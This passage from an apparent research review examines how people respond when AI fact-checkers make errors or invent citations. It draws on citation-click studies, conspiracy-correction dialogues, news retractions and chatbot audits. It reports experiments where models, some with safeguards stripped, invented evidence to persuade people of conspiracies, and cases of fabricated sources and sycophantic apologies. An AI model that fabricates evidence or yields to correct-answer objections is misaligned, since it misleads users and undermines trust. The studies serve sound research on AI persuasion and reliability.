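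People open more citations in experiments than outside them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references but still ignored most of them. They were satisfied with nearly all of the systems.

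| Setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI Overview (Chapekis and colleagues) | Visits with a click on a cited source | 1% |
| ChatGPT at home (Shi and colleagues) | Sessions that led to another website | 5.4% |
| Own questions on a test website (Ding and colleagues) | Answers where the person viewed a citation's address | 9.8% |
| Students judging ChatGPT's accuracy (Ouyang and Narechania) | Click rate on references | about 12% |
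| Difficult questions, no other searching allowed (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance*) | Answers where the person opened a source | 25.8% |
| Difficult questions on a video call with a researcher (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance*) | Answers where the person checked a source | 63.8% |

The measures differ, but people open sources more often in settings further from everyday life. An experiment in which a quarter of people open a source will therefore overestimate how often ordinary users catch a bad one.

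People also varied widely around these averages. In the experiment with 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that checking depended mostly on personal habit. More citations may increase checking a little. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58% of the people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may be accidental, because five citation numbers are easier to brush with the mouse than one.

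Specialists don't always check citations either. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in research papers, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check the references in papers they reviewed. Of 75 researchers who used AI, 13 said they had cited papers it suggested without reading them.

People who open a source can still miss the error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who opened a source when the AI was wrong got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. A hallucinated citation should be easier to catch because there is no page to misread, though a user may mistake a dead link for a real page that has gone offline.

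### An unchecked citation helps the system and a checked one exposes it

A hallucinated citation raises trust a little if nobody opens it. Li and Aral's figures suggest a gain of 0.08 points on the seven-point scale for answers with one bad link. If somebody does open it, the damage to trust may be large, so the net effect depends on how often people look.

| Share of users who open the citation | Loss per catch needed to cancel the gain |
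|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 points |
| 10% | 0.7 points |
| 26% | 0.2 points |

At the rate for AI Overviews, the loss would have to be larger than the 1-to-7 scale allows. Based on that one answer, people would on average trust a fact-checker that invents citations more than one that cites nothing.

This sum leaves out later answers. The gain from an unopened citation probably lasts no longer than the answer it belongs to, but someone who catches an invented source may treat the next 50 answers differently. If the effect lasted that long, a loss of 0.16 points would be enough to cancel the gain, even if only 1% of users opened the citation. Users also become more likely to catch an invented source over time. A user who meets 50 hallucinated citations and opens 1% of the citations they see has about a 40% chance of opening at least one of the 50.

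How much hallucinated citations damage a fact-checker's reputation depends mainly on how long catching one affects a user's trust. Researchers have tested the effect of citations that users don't open, but with single broken links and irrelevant pages rather than convincing fake references. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to discover that a cited source doesn't exist and then measured how they treated later answers.

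Ding and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a single detected error. They compared participants' trust ratings for the three questions before a citation check and the three after it, expecting trust to fall when the citation was random. They found no significant change. But only 83 people checked any citations, and only some of those had random ones, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall. Finding an odd-looking web address is also much less serious than finding that a cited source doesn't exist.

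Interviews suggest that some people react more strongly. A participant in the video-call study became less confident in an answer when some of its links didn't open or led to irrelevant pages. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), a participant noticed that an answer cited one website several times as though it were several sources, and said, "I should have checked the citations on the other answer as well."

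Repeatedly encountering hallucinated citations may also weaken people's reaction to them. In the *GhostCite* survey, 31 of the 75 researchers who used AI said they came across them often or very often, yet they evidently still used it. The survey can't show how common it is to give up AI because of invented references, since anyone who had done so would not be among the 75.

An experiment could settle much of this by telling some participants that a correct verdict cited a source that doesn't exist, and telling others that a verdict with real sources was wrong. By the earlier calculation, the invented source should often lower reliance more. But users may forgive the invented source because the verdict was right, and lower their reliance more after the wrong verdict.

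## Conversations in which an AI system corrects a false belief

Some people who disagree with a fact-checker's verdict argue with it instead of opening its sources. In a corrective dialogue, an AI system answers their arguments and uses evidence to try to correct their false belief. The AI may make a dozen checkable claims in a few minutes, and any of them could be wrong.

Most experiments on these conversations concern conspiracy theories. The researchers tell the AI which side to argue, whereas an AI fact-checker has to reach its own verdict. But both systems can invent evidence.

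### From a stated belief to a second rating

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced the procedure that later studies copied. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

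The AI then received the participant's own words and rating, and an instruction to change the participant's mind. Suppose someone thinks the moon landing was staged because the flag seems to flutter where there is no air. The AI can reply that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge, and the participant can accept this, object, or give another reason. After three exchanges, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the statement again. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

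Belief fell more after these conversations than after the unrelated ones, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. The conversations reduced participants' belief by about a fifth on average. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had these conversations ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not risen again when the researchers asked ten days and two months later.

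These are the figures as first published. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In a summary for the journal's publisher, Meagan Phelan describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows that a code-merging error had added to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The average reduction in belief is still about 20%.

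A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Many popular conspiracy theories are decades old, so the model had plenty of published rebuttals to draw on. Participants therefore had few errors to catch, and the experiments could not show how catching one would have changed their reliance on the AI.

### Which part of the conversation changes minds

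In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
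| First | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard one. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and sympathy for the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Two further versions changed how the researchers measured belief, which made no clear difference.

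In the second experiment, a single message had an estimated 79% of the standard conversation's effect. This makes the result more relevant to fact-checking, since many people read only one answer.

The experiments were too small to rule out minor contributions from the other features. In the first, the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and logical argument. A separate analysis of the AI's messages found that belief fell further when the AI used more factual rebuttal or cited more sources and experts. Building rapport made no difference. This analysis is correlational, but it suggests that citations help persuade people as well as raising their trust a little.

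Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations in which an AI fact-checked each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong did.

People don't seem to change their minds mainly because they defer to AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further and conclude that chatbots succeed even though people know they are talking to AI. Trust in AI helps somewhat. In pooled data from three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that each extra point of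 trust on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change, but people with fairly low trust still changed by about 11 points.

Still, participants had to take the AI's word for most of what it told them. Someone who has never heard of the rod that held up the flag on the moon can't check it mid-conversation. They may find the explanation convincing because it fits the photograph, but it would fit just as well if the AI had made it up. If the AI persuades people mostly with facts, it can also persuade them with invented ones until somebody checks.

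Even an accurate AI makes enough claims that some will probably be wrong. If 1% of its claims were wrong and the errors were random, about one in eight conversations with 13 claims would contain an error. A user who missed the error would come away with a better-founded belief about the moon landing but an exaggerated idea of how reliable the AI is.

### Events too recent for the AI to know about

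An AI can't draw on decades of rebuttals when an event happened last week. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations about two such events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They ran each experiment within about eleven days of the event, with 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views about it.

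Belief fell by 7.0 points more after a conversation about the Trump shooting than after a chat about an unrelated topic, and by 7.5 points more for the Kirk shooting. These effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories, though the studies differed in other ways, including the AI models they used.

The AI's training had ended before the shootings, so the researchers put a summary of news reports in its instructions. For the Trump shooting, this summary was its only source and included confirmed facts, rumours that journalists had already disproved, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. For the Kirk shooting, the AI could also search the web. The results therefore show what a carefully briefed AI can do, whereas a chatbot that someone asks about a shooting an hour afterwards has no such briefing.

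Even with the briefing, the AI told 34 participants that Kirk had not been killed, an error in about 3% of the conversations about the shooting. It happened in about 1% of the conversations with conspiracy believers and about 6% of those with everyone else. This may be because the AI was looking for misinformation to correct and, when a participant offered none, sometimes mistook the killing itself for a false rumour. The researchers also classified the AI's persuasive strategies but don't seem to have had the rest of its claims fact-checked.

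Many of those 34 people probably knew that the AI was wrong, since the killing was national news. But the researchers had asked about trust in AI only before the conversation. A month later, they invited the seven conspiracy believers among the 34 to a follow-up survey. Six responded, in line with the 86% return rate for everyone who had discussed the shooting with the AI. The survey asked about conspiracy beliefs rather than trust in AI, and seven people would be too few to show how a blatant error affects trust.

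After the Trump shooting, when investigators knew little about the gunman, the AI used fewer factual arguments than in conversations about older theories and more often pointed out how much was still unknown. Such answers give users fewer claims that they might later find to be wrong, and belief still fell by about 7 points.

Some participants read a fact-checked sheet with 15 pieces of information instead of talking to the AI, and their belief ended only about one point lower than that of people who had chatted about something else. Facts seem to work much better when they address the reader's own reasons, as even the single tailored message did.

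### An AI that argues for the conspiracy

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether false evidence persuades people as well as true evidence. In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The AI argued for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence.

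Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, but the difference in size between these changes could be due to chance. An automated fact-checker rated 26.5% of the AI's supporting claims false when it argued for the theory and 11.8% when it argued against it.

Participants liked the more dishonest AI better. Those it had argued towards the theory rated its arguments as stronger than the other group did (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 points in the other group. The difference is small, but it is bad for user calibration, because trust rose more after the conversations with more false claims. People may simply find it more pleasant to be told that their suspicions are justified than to be told they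 are wrong.

Removing the safeguards did not matter, as the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points in the second experiment. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% sure after the AI supplied invented evidence.

In the third experiment, when the researchers instructed the AI to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory but still lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against one. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead.

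The remaining 4.6 points came partly from true statements that the AI had selected or arranged to mislead. A user who checked every sentence of such an answer might find no error.

The AI also made errors when it argued for the truth. Under the accuracy instruction, the automated fact-checker rated 4.0% of the AI's claims against the theories false. With about 12 checkable claims per conversation, up to two in five conversations could contain at least one false claim. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations and the automated fact-checker also makes mistakes.

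The fourth experiment compared four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to support a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers have since released newer models, but the contrast shows that training can determine whether a model will mislead people on request.

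Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Frequent users may have become more careful after catching more mistakes, but the researchers did not ask about this.

### After participants learned that the AI had misled them

To avoid leaving participants with false beliefs, the researchers showed a notice to everyone whom the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory, saying that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. These participants then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. This differs from a chatbot correcting its own error, because a separate instance made the corrections. Afterwards, participants rated their belief a third time.

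In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this debriefing and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended 10% sure.

In the first experiment, people who heard the AI argue against the theory from the beginning finished 12.1 points below their starting level of belief. The people it misled and then debriefed also ended below their starting level, but they finished about 6 points higher than the first group. Some of the false evidence may have stuck, or the debriefing may have been less persuasive than a full conversation.

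Participants accepted corrections from a second AI minutes after learning that the first had deceived them. This suggests that their reliance survived, although the researchers' written notice may have caused much of the drop in the false belief before the second AI responded. Participants could also blame the researchers, who had told the first AI to mislead them, whereas a user who catches an everyday chatbot inventing a source can blame only the chatbot and may decide that it does so all the time.

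The researchers measured trust in AI before the conversation and straight after it, but not after the debriefing, when participants learned that the AI had misled them. Trust rose by 0.52 points over the conversation, but the experiments don't show whether it fell after the debriefing, or by how much.

### What an invented source could undo

Suppose an AI fact-checker persuades someone that the moon landing wasn't a hoax, and the person then finds that one of its sources, an engineer's memoir, doesn't exist. They might believe in the hoax again, trust the fact-checker less, or become more suspicious of anyone who debunks conspiracy theories. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, they might stop using the fact-checker but still accept that a rod held the flag out.

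How much of the old belief should return after a user finds an error depends on how they treat the rest of the evidence. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 65.9. Suppose this drop rested equally on 13 factual claims. If the user discarded only the claim with the invented source, belief would rise by about a point. The actual rise might be smaller, because the AI's short answers contained a third fewer claims and lowered belief at least as much. If the user instead halved the weight of every claim, belief would rise by about 7 points, and if they dismissed everything the AI had said, it would return to 80.5.

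The user could reasonably dismiss the whole correction if the invented source shows that the AI was writing from memory, as in the earlier calculation. But they can look up the rod themselves in a minute and keep that part of the correction, whatever they now think of the AI.

The fourth experiment on AI that argues for conspiracies offers some evidence about whether a false belief returns. After the AI had argued people out of a theory, they talked to a second AI that corrected any false claims the first one had made, and their belief in the theory stayed lower. So a correction can last after people learn that some of its evidence was false, at least when they immediately get better evidence. A user who clicks a dead link gets no replacement. The second AI may also have had little to correct in some conversations, and the experiment did not separately test the effect of discovering that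 a source doesn't exist.

None of these studies measured trust in the AI after participants discovered that it had made a false claim. These conversations raise trust, so by the counting benchmark an invented source might damage trust more after a successful correction than before it. Losing the AI's help would also matter, because the conversations don't seem to lastingly improve users' own ability to judge claims, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025).

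The studies also didn't measure how a detected error affects trust in other corrections, which could be its most harmful effect. Somebody who already suspects a cover-up could take a fabricated source as proof of one, and then distrust human fact-checkers as well. The studies did test whether a successful correction also changes other beliefs. In the 2024 experiments, belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed fell by about 3 points. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with an AI were also less likely to see a cover-up in a second attempt two months later. But discussing Kirk's assassination with the AI did not make people less suspicious about a church shooting that followed. Distrust of a discredited correction might sometimes spread in the same way.

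One experiment could separate the three outcomes. In a standard conversation, the AI would cite a fake source to a random half of the participants and a real source for the same claim to the rest. The researchers would then show each participant whether the source exists. Everyone would rate their belief and their trust in the AI again, then read a human fact-checker's correction of a different theory and say whether they believed the correction. The researchers should repeat the questions two months later, as in the 2024 study, because people may forget the facts and remember only that the AI made something up.

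## What happens when news organisations admit errors

Researchers showed people that a news outlet had got a story wrong and found that their trust in the outlet fell only a little. No one has yet run this experiment with AI fact-checkers.

### One false story

Shehroze Chaudry told *The New York Times* and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) about his supposed life in the terrorist group ISIS, and both organisations later retracted their stories. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) used the case in an experiment with 2,862 people in the United States. Few participants were likely to know about it, since only six of 253 people in an earlier survey of the same pool could identify the *Times* retraction.

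All participants first saw a simulated Twitter feed in which the CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an ISIS executioner. They rated the claim's accuracy and their trust in the CBC, each on a four-point scale. They then saw a second feed, which differed between five groups. One group saw nothing more about the story. Another saw the CBC retract it because the reporting "fell short of our standards", and another saw a third party ask why anyone had published such an unreliable source. The remaining two groups saw both tweets, in opposite orders. All participants then rated the claim and the CBC again.

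| Tweets in the second feed | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Third party's criticism | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The changes are relative to the group that saw no correction, in which 63.3% of people thought the claim was somewhat or very accurate. Among those who saw only the criticism, 53.2% thought so, as did 19.0% of those who saw only the retraction.

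The first group read the same false report but never learned it was false, so the table shows the effect of finding out about an error. But Freitag and colleagues measured trust rather than reliance, and only immediately after the second feed.

The loss of trust was small. Ratings fell by an average of 0.11 points, equivalent to one person in nine lowering their rating by one step and nobody else changing theirs. The retraction improved beliefs by 0.91 standard deviations and reduced trust by 0.12.

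A small fall in trust is reasonable by the counting benchmark if people credited the CBC with a long record of accurate reporting. Most Americans have little direct experience of the CBC, but they may have judged it by what they knew of other established broadcasters. Corrections reduced trust most among people who trusted the news media most, which also fits the benchmark.

### Why the researchers call it a dilemma

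Retracting a story helps readers but damages the outlet's standing. An editor who cares about informing people should still do it, though one who cares only about the outlet's standing might prefer to say nothing.

In the experiment, admitting the error before anyone else complained did not prevent the loss of trust. People who saw the retraction before the criticism trusted the CBC slightly less than people who saw the criticism first, though the difference could be due to chance.

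Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, argues that outlets should still correct their mistakes, because "you're going to take the hit anyway" when someone else points them out. Another of the researchers quotes him in an account of the study, News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), and describes the results as a disappointing surprise.

The figures only partly support Nyhan's argument. If nobody else noticed the error, a retraction lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points. If a third party criticised the story, trust fell by 0.06 points when the CBC stayed silent and by 0.14 or 0.17 when it also retracted. Retracting therefore lowered trust by a further 0.08 to 0.11 points even when the criticism was certain to come. An outlet that cared only about how much people trusted it an hour later would do best to stay silent.

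The experiment probably understates how much silence about an error harms a news organisation. The third party only asked questions, as critics on social media often do, and a critic who proved the story false could have done more damage. Participants also never learned that the CBC had known about the mistake and hidden it. Readers who learned this could reasonably judge the CBC much more harshly, because it would be evidence about its honesty as well as its accuracy.

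Retraction also informed people more efficiently. For each point by which beliefs improved, the CBC lost about 0.38 points of trust when the third party tweeted the criticism and 0.13 when the CBC tweeted its own retraction. People who saw both the retraction and the criticism had less accurate beliefs than those who saw only the retraction. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the second message diluted the first or confused readers.

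The balance could change after a few months. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, note that people update their beliefs very well after a correction but usually drift back towards what they believed before. Nobody knows whether lost trust also returns to its earlier level. If it doesn't, readers could eventually forget what the outlet corrected but still remember that it makes mistakes.

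Freitag and colleagues tested one story, on a subject few people were following, from an outlet most participants didn't know well. Even so, corrections generally improved Republicans' beliefs less than other people's. This difference might be larger for a story about an American election from an outlet that one party already dislikes.

### Smaller corrections

Most corrections fix a misspelled name or a wrong figure and don't change the main story. Before Freitag and colleagues' study, the only experiment on how corrections affect trust was by Karlsson and colleagues (2014) in Sweden. Readers trusted a news story with a correction to the cost of a water park no more than the same story without the correction. In surveys, however, people say they value news organisations that admit mistakes. They may sincerely approve of corrections in general without trusting an outlet more when they read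 one.

The newer evidence is mixed. *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it* reports two experiments in which people heard news reports that the source either corrected or left uncorrected. After a correction, people relied less on the original claim but trusted the source as much as before. Negative wording did reduce trust.

This need not contradict the CBC result. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Freitag and colleagues detected it with fewer than 600 per group because they had also measured each person's trust beforehand, which removes much of the noise. Both sets of results are consistent with a loss of trust close to zero.

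De Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026), in *Explain Yourself*, randomly assigned 178 people to read science and technology articles with or without corrections, and with or without an explanation of why corrections are valuable. Corrections lowered readers' opinion of the author's expertise. The explanation raised trust in the article and the author, and offset some of the harm corrections did to trust in journalism.

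With about 90 people on each side of a comparison, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, over three times the size of the fall in trust in the CBC. Studies this small often overestimate the effects they find. But an outlet could easily put a sentence or two of explanation next to every correction.

Many newsrooms have written corrections policies. The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations, requires signatories of its code to publish one and follow it. These policies ease the dilemma somewhat, because an editor who has publicly promised to correct mistakes no longer weighs the harm of admitting each one. Research on corrections has mostly tested single messages, so it can't show whether having a policy increases readers' trust in an outlet over the years.

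### Correcting other people's claims

A fact-checker spends most of its time correcting other people's claims, and this can also reduce trust, even when the fact-checker is right.

*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (Bachmann and Valenzuela, 2023) reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people in total. The experiments varied whether fact-checks explained their methods, whether they used arousing images and which political side they suited. All the formats reduced false beliefs by similar amounts. But people who read political fact-checks trusted the news less and saw the media as more biased than the control groups did, especially when the fact-check debunked something that suited their own side.

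Readers can distrust a debunking even when they have no stake in the claim. According to *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* (Dolan, 2024), Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn had 691 people rate how likely eight political or economic claims were to be true. Each participant then read a real fact-check that either confirmed or debunked one of the claims. Participants distrusted the journalist more after a debunking than after a confirmation, whether they were liberal or conservative, and even if they had already suspected that the claim was false.

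The fact-checks were real, so the confirmed and debunked claims presumably covered different subjects, which could explain some of the gap. The second study largely avoids this problem. It used articles about a brand's time-saving cooking hacks, which worked in one version of the story and failed in the other, according to the researchers' summary for Nieman Lab (2024). The debunking version again attracted more distrust.

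Participants found debunkings more surprising, wanted more evidence before believing them, and more often suspected the journalist of exploiting the situation. Stein stresses that he and Meyersohn studied journalists who correct other people, not outlets that correct themselves. Readers have good evidence of an error when an outlet admits one, whereas the only evidence against a journalist who debunks a cooking hack is that the news is unwelcome or unexpected.

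If the same holds for AI fact-checkers, they lose a little trust with every correct "false" verdict, even before anyone has caught them in a mistake. Liao and colleagues compared AI and human fact-checkers only on posts marked as false, so their study can't show whether an AI system would gain trust by confirming a claim.

Other studies suggest that the penalty doesn't build up. Wouters, Wittner Franckx and colleagues (2026), in *Does fact-checking influence media trust?*, surveyed the same people in Flanders three times in the six months before the 2024 elections. People who came across more fact-checks tended to trust the media more, but changes in exposure did not predict later changes in trust, or vice versa. In an experiment during Argentina's 2021 election campaign, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2025), in *The fact-checking dilemma*, found that fact-checks improved the fact-checker's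 reputation but also made the fact-checker seem politically biased.

The experiments measured reactions a few minutes after one article, while the Flemish survey followed people for months as they read whatever they liked. A brief dip after each debunking could disappear before the next round of the survey. People who dislike fact-checks can also avoid them in ordinary life, but not in an experiment.

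### What remains after a retraction

Losing trust in a source is separate from giving up the false belief, which people often do only partly. Among people who saw only the CBC's retraction, 19% still thought the claim accurate. This may be rational, because a retraction withdraws the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false, and some people may have thought it likely that at least one Canadian had become an ISIS executioner. Freitag and colleagues first asked about the claim after people had read the false tweet, so nobody knows how many would have believed it without the tweet.

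In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis avoided this difficulty by using a game in which they could calculate exactly what people should believe. A computer puts a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, into a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". It draws a ball, shows its colour and puts it back. The player doesn't learn whether it was the truth ball, and has to estimate the chance that the truth ball is yellow.

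Suppose the first ball drawn is yellow. Three of the five balls in the box are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, and two are if it is blue, so the chance that the truth ball is yellow rises from 50% to 60%. If the second ball is blue, the chance falls back to 50%. If the player then learns that the blue ball was a noise ball, the estimate should return to 60%, because that draw carried no information. Drawing a yellow ball third, instead of learning this, would also raise the chance to 60%.

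A new ball shifted players' estimates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and an equivalent retraction shifted them by 3.7 points less, or about half as far. The main estimates come from 366 of the 1,212 participants. They were almost the same for players recruited in 2020 and in 2024 on two different websites. Players who were better at quantitative tasks showed the same pattern.

The researchers argue that a retraction is harder to process than new evidence. A yellow ball is direct evidence that the truth ball is yellow, but when players learn that an earlier ball was noise, they have to remember its colour and work out what they would have thought without it. Players took about 6% longer over retractions, made larger errors and gave more variable answers. They did better when the retraction concerned the latest ball, since they could go back to their previous estimate.

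People who learn of an error in an AI fact-checker's answer often have to disregard something they were told, as they do after a news correction. Suppose a fact-checker argues against the moon hoax by citing an engineer's memoir that doesn't exist. Someone who learns this should believe what they would have believed without the citation, but it will probably still partly persuade them. Catching the invention in the same conversation should help more than catching it weeks later.

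The game doesn't measure trust. A player who learns that one ball was noise has no reason to doubt the next ball, but a user who catches an AI fact-checker inventing a source has reason to doubt the next source it cites.

### Why a chatbot is not a newspaper

An outlet's correction can reach many of the people who read the mistake. If a newspaper misreports a rise in bus fares and prints a correction, even a reader who missed the original can see that the paper got it wrong. If a chatbot gives the same wrong figure to 500 people and one objects, it may correct itself only to that person and leave the other 499 misinformed.

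A news outlet that publishes a retraction loses some trust with every reader who sees it, while a chatbot that admits a mistake in a private conversation risks the trust of one user. The chatbot's developer has less to lose from the admission, but also less to fear from the error, because nobody else hears of it. Chatbots that answer in public are closer to the CBC's situation. For example, other people can read and challenge the fact-checks that Grok posts on X.

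Readers can also look up an outlet's past corrections, though a short list may mean either careful reporting or poor checking. Most chatbot users have no such list.

An outlet's retraction is strong evidence that the story was wrong, because editors have strong reasons to avoid retracting. A chatbot's apology is weaker evidence, because the chatbot loses little by apologising and may back down when a user objects to a correct answer. The user then takes the apology as confirmation that the answer was wrong.

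The most important difference may be who made the mistake. Readers in de Vos and colleagues' study rated the author's expertise lower, but an outlet can employ hundreds of authors, so a reader who decides that one reporter is careless can still trust the others. But the same chatbot that got the bus fares wrong will also answer the next question, about medicines or an election, and people already tend to assume that an algorithm will repeat its mistakes. On this reasoning, trust should fall further after an AI fact-checker's error than the 0.11 points that the CBC lost.

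## Surveys, interviews and studies of systems in use

People who check the news with a chatbot have no experimenter to tell them which answers were wrong. Audits give a rough idea of how many errors users could catch, and surveys and usage records show some of what users do after they catch one.

### How often the answers are wrong

In one of the largest audits, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC led the work and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated it. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

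*AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) describes a sourcing error by ChatGPT. When asked whether Turkey is in the EU, it linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about the EU's enlargement goals for 2040. There is no official EU policy of that name either.

Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. In an earlier BBC audit using the same method, more than half of the answers had significant issues, according to DW. Chatbots seem to have improved somewhat during 2025, though the second audit covered many more countries and languages.

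In 2026, the company Forum AI put 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, health and other subjects to four chatbots. Its report, *Introducing NewsBench*, found that about 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. The table shows each chatbot's error rate and the accuracy a user would infer if, as assumed in the earlier example, they noticed only one error in five.

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Answers read up to the first noticed error, on average | Accuracy the user would infer in the long run |
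|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 56 | 98% |
| Gemini | 25% | 20 | 95% |
| Claude | 41% | 12 | 92% |
| Grok | 43% | 12 | 91% |

The Grok user catches errors sooner but ends up with the more inflated estimate, 91% for a system that gives error-free answers 57% of the time.

Many of these errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars, and an answer with a wrong date can still reach the right verdict. Forum AI also used AI judges, which agreed with its human experts 86% of the time. The judges are therefore too imprecise to rank Claude above Grok, and ChatGPT's 9% is uncertain. Claude cited the best sources of the four on average, so a user who judged its answers by the quality of their links would have overrated them.

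A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, comes closer to fact-checking. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the false story was true. One, for example, asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared.

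NPR counted muddled answers as failures. In one, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation.

These audits count different things, so they can't show how much chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026. In NewsGuard's earlier audits, the rate of falsehoods from Mistral's chatbot was 37% in both 2024 and 2025, according to Euronews (2025). By 2025 the chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, which gave them more chances to be wrong. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that they responded to every one of NewsGuard's prompts that year.

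The popular chatbots now search the web, as all six in the July 2026 test could. Web search alone doesn't make verdicts reliable, but in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that checked claims from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each verdict label equally.

### Errors that are gone the next day

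Chatbots do worst on claims that nobody has checked yet. Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact have asked several models about each claim just before publishing an article on it. Full Fact (2026) lists 39 major errors from the first five months. It doesn't report how many questions the reporters asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.
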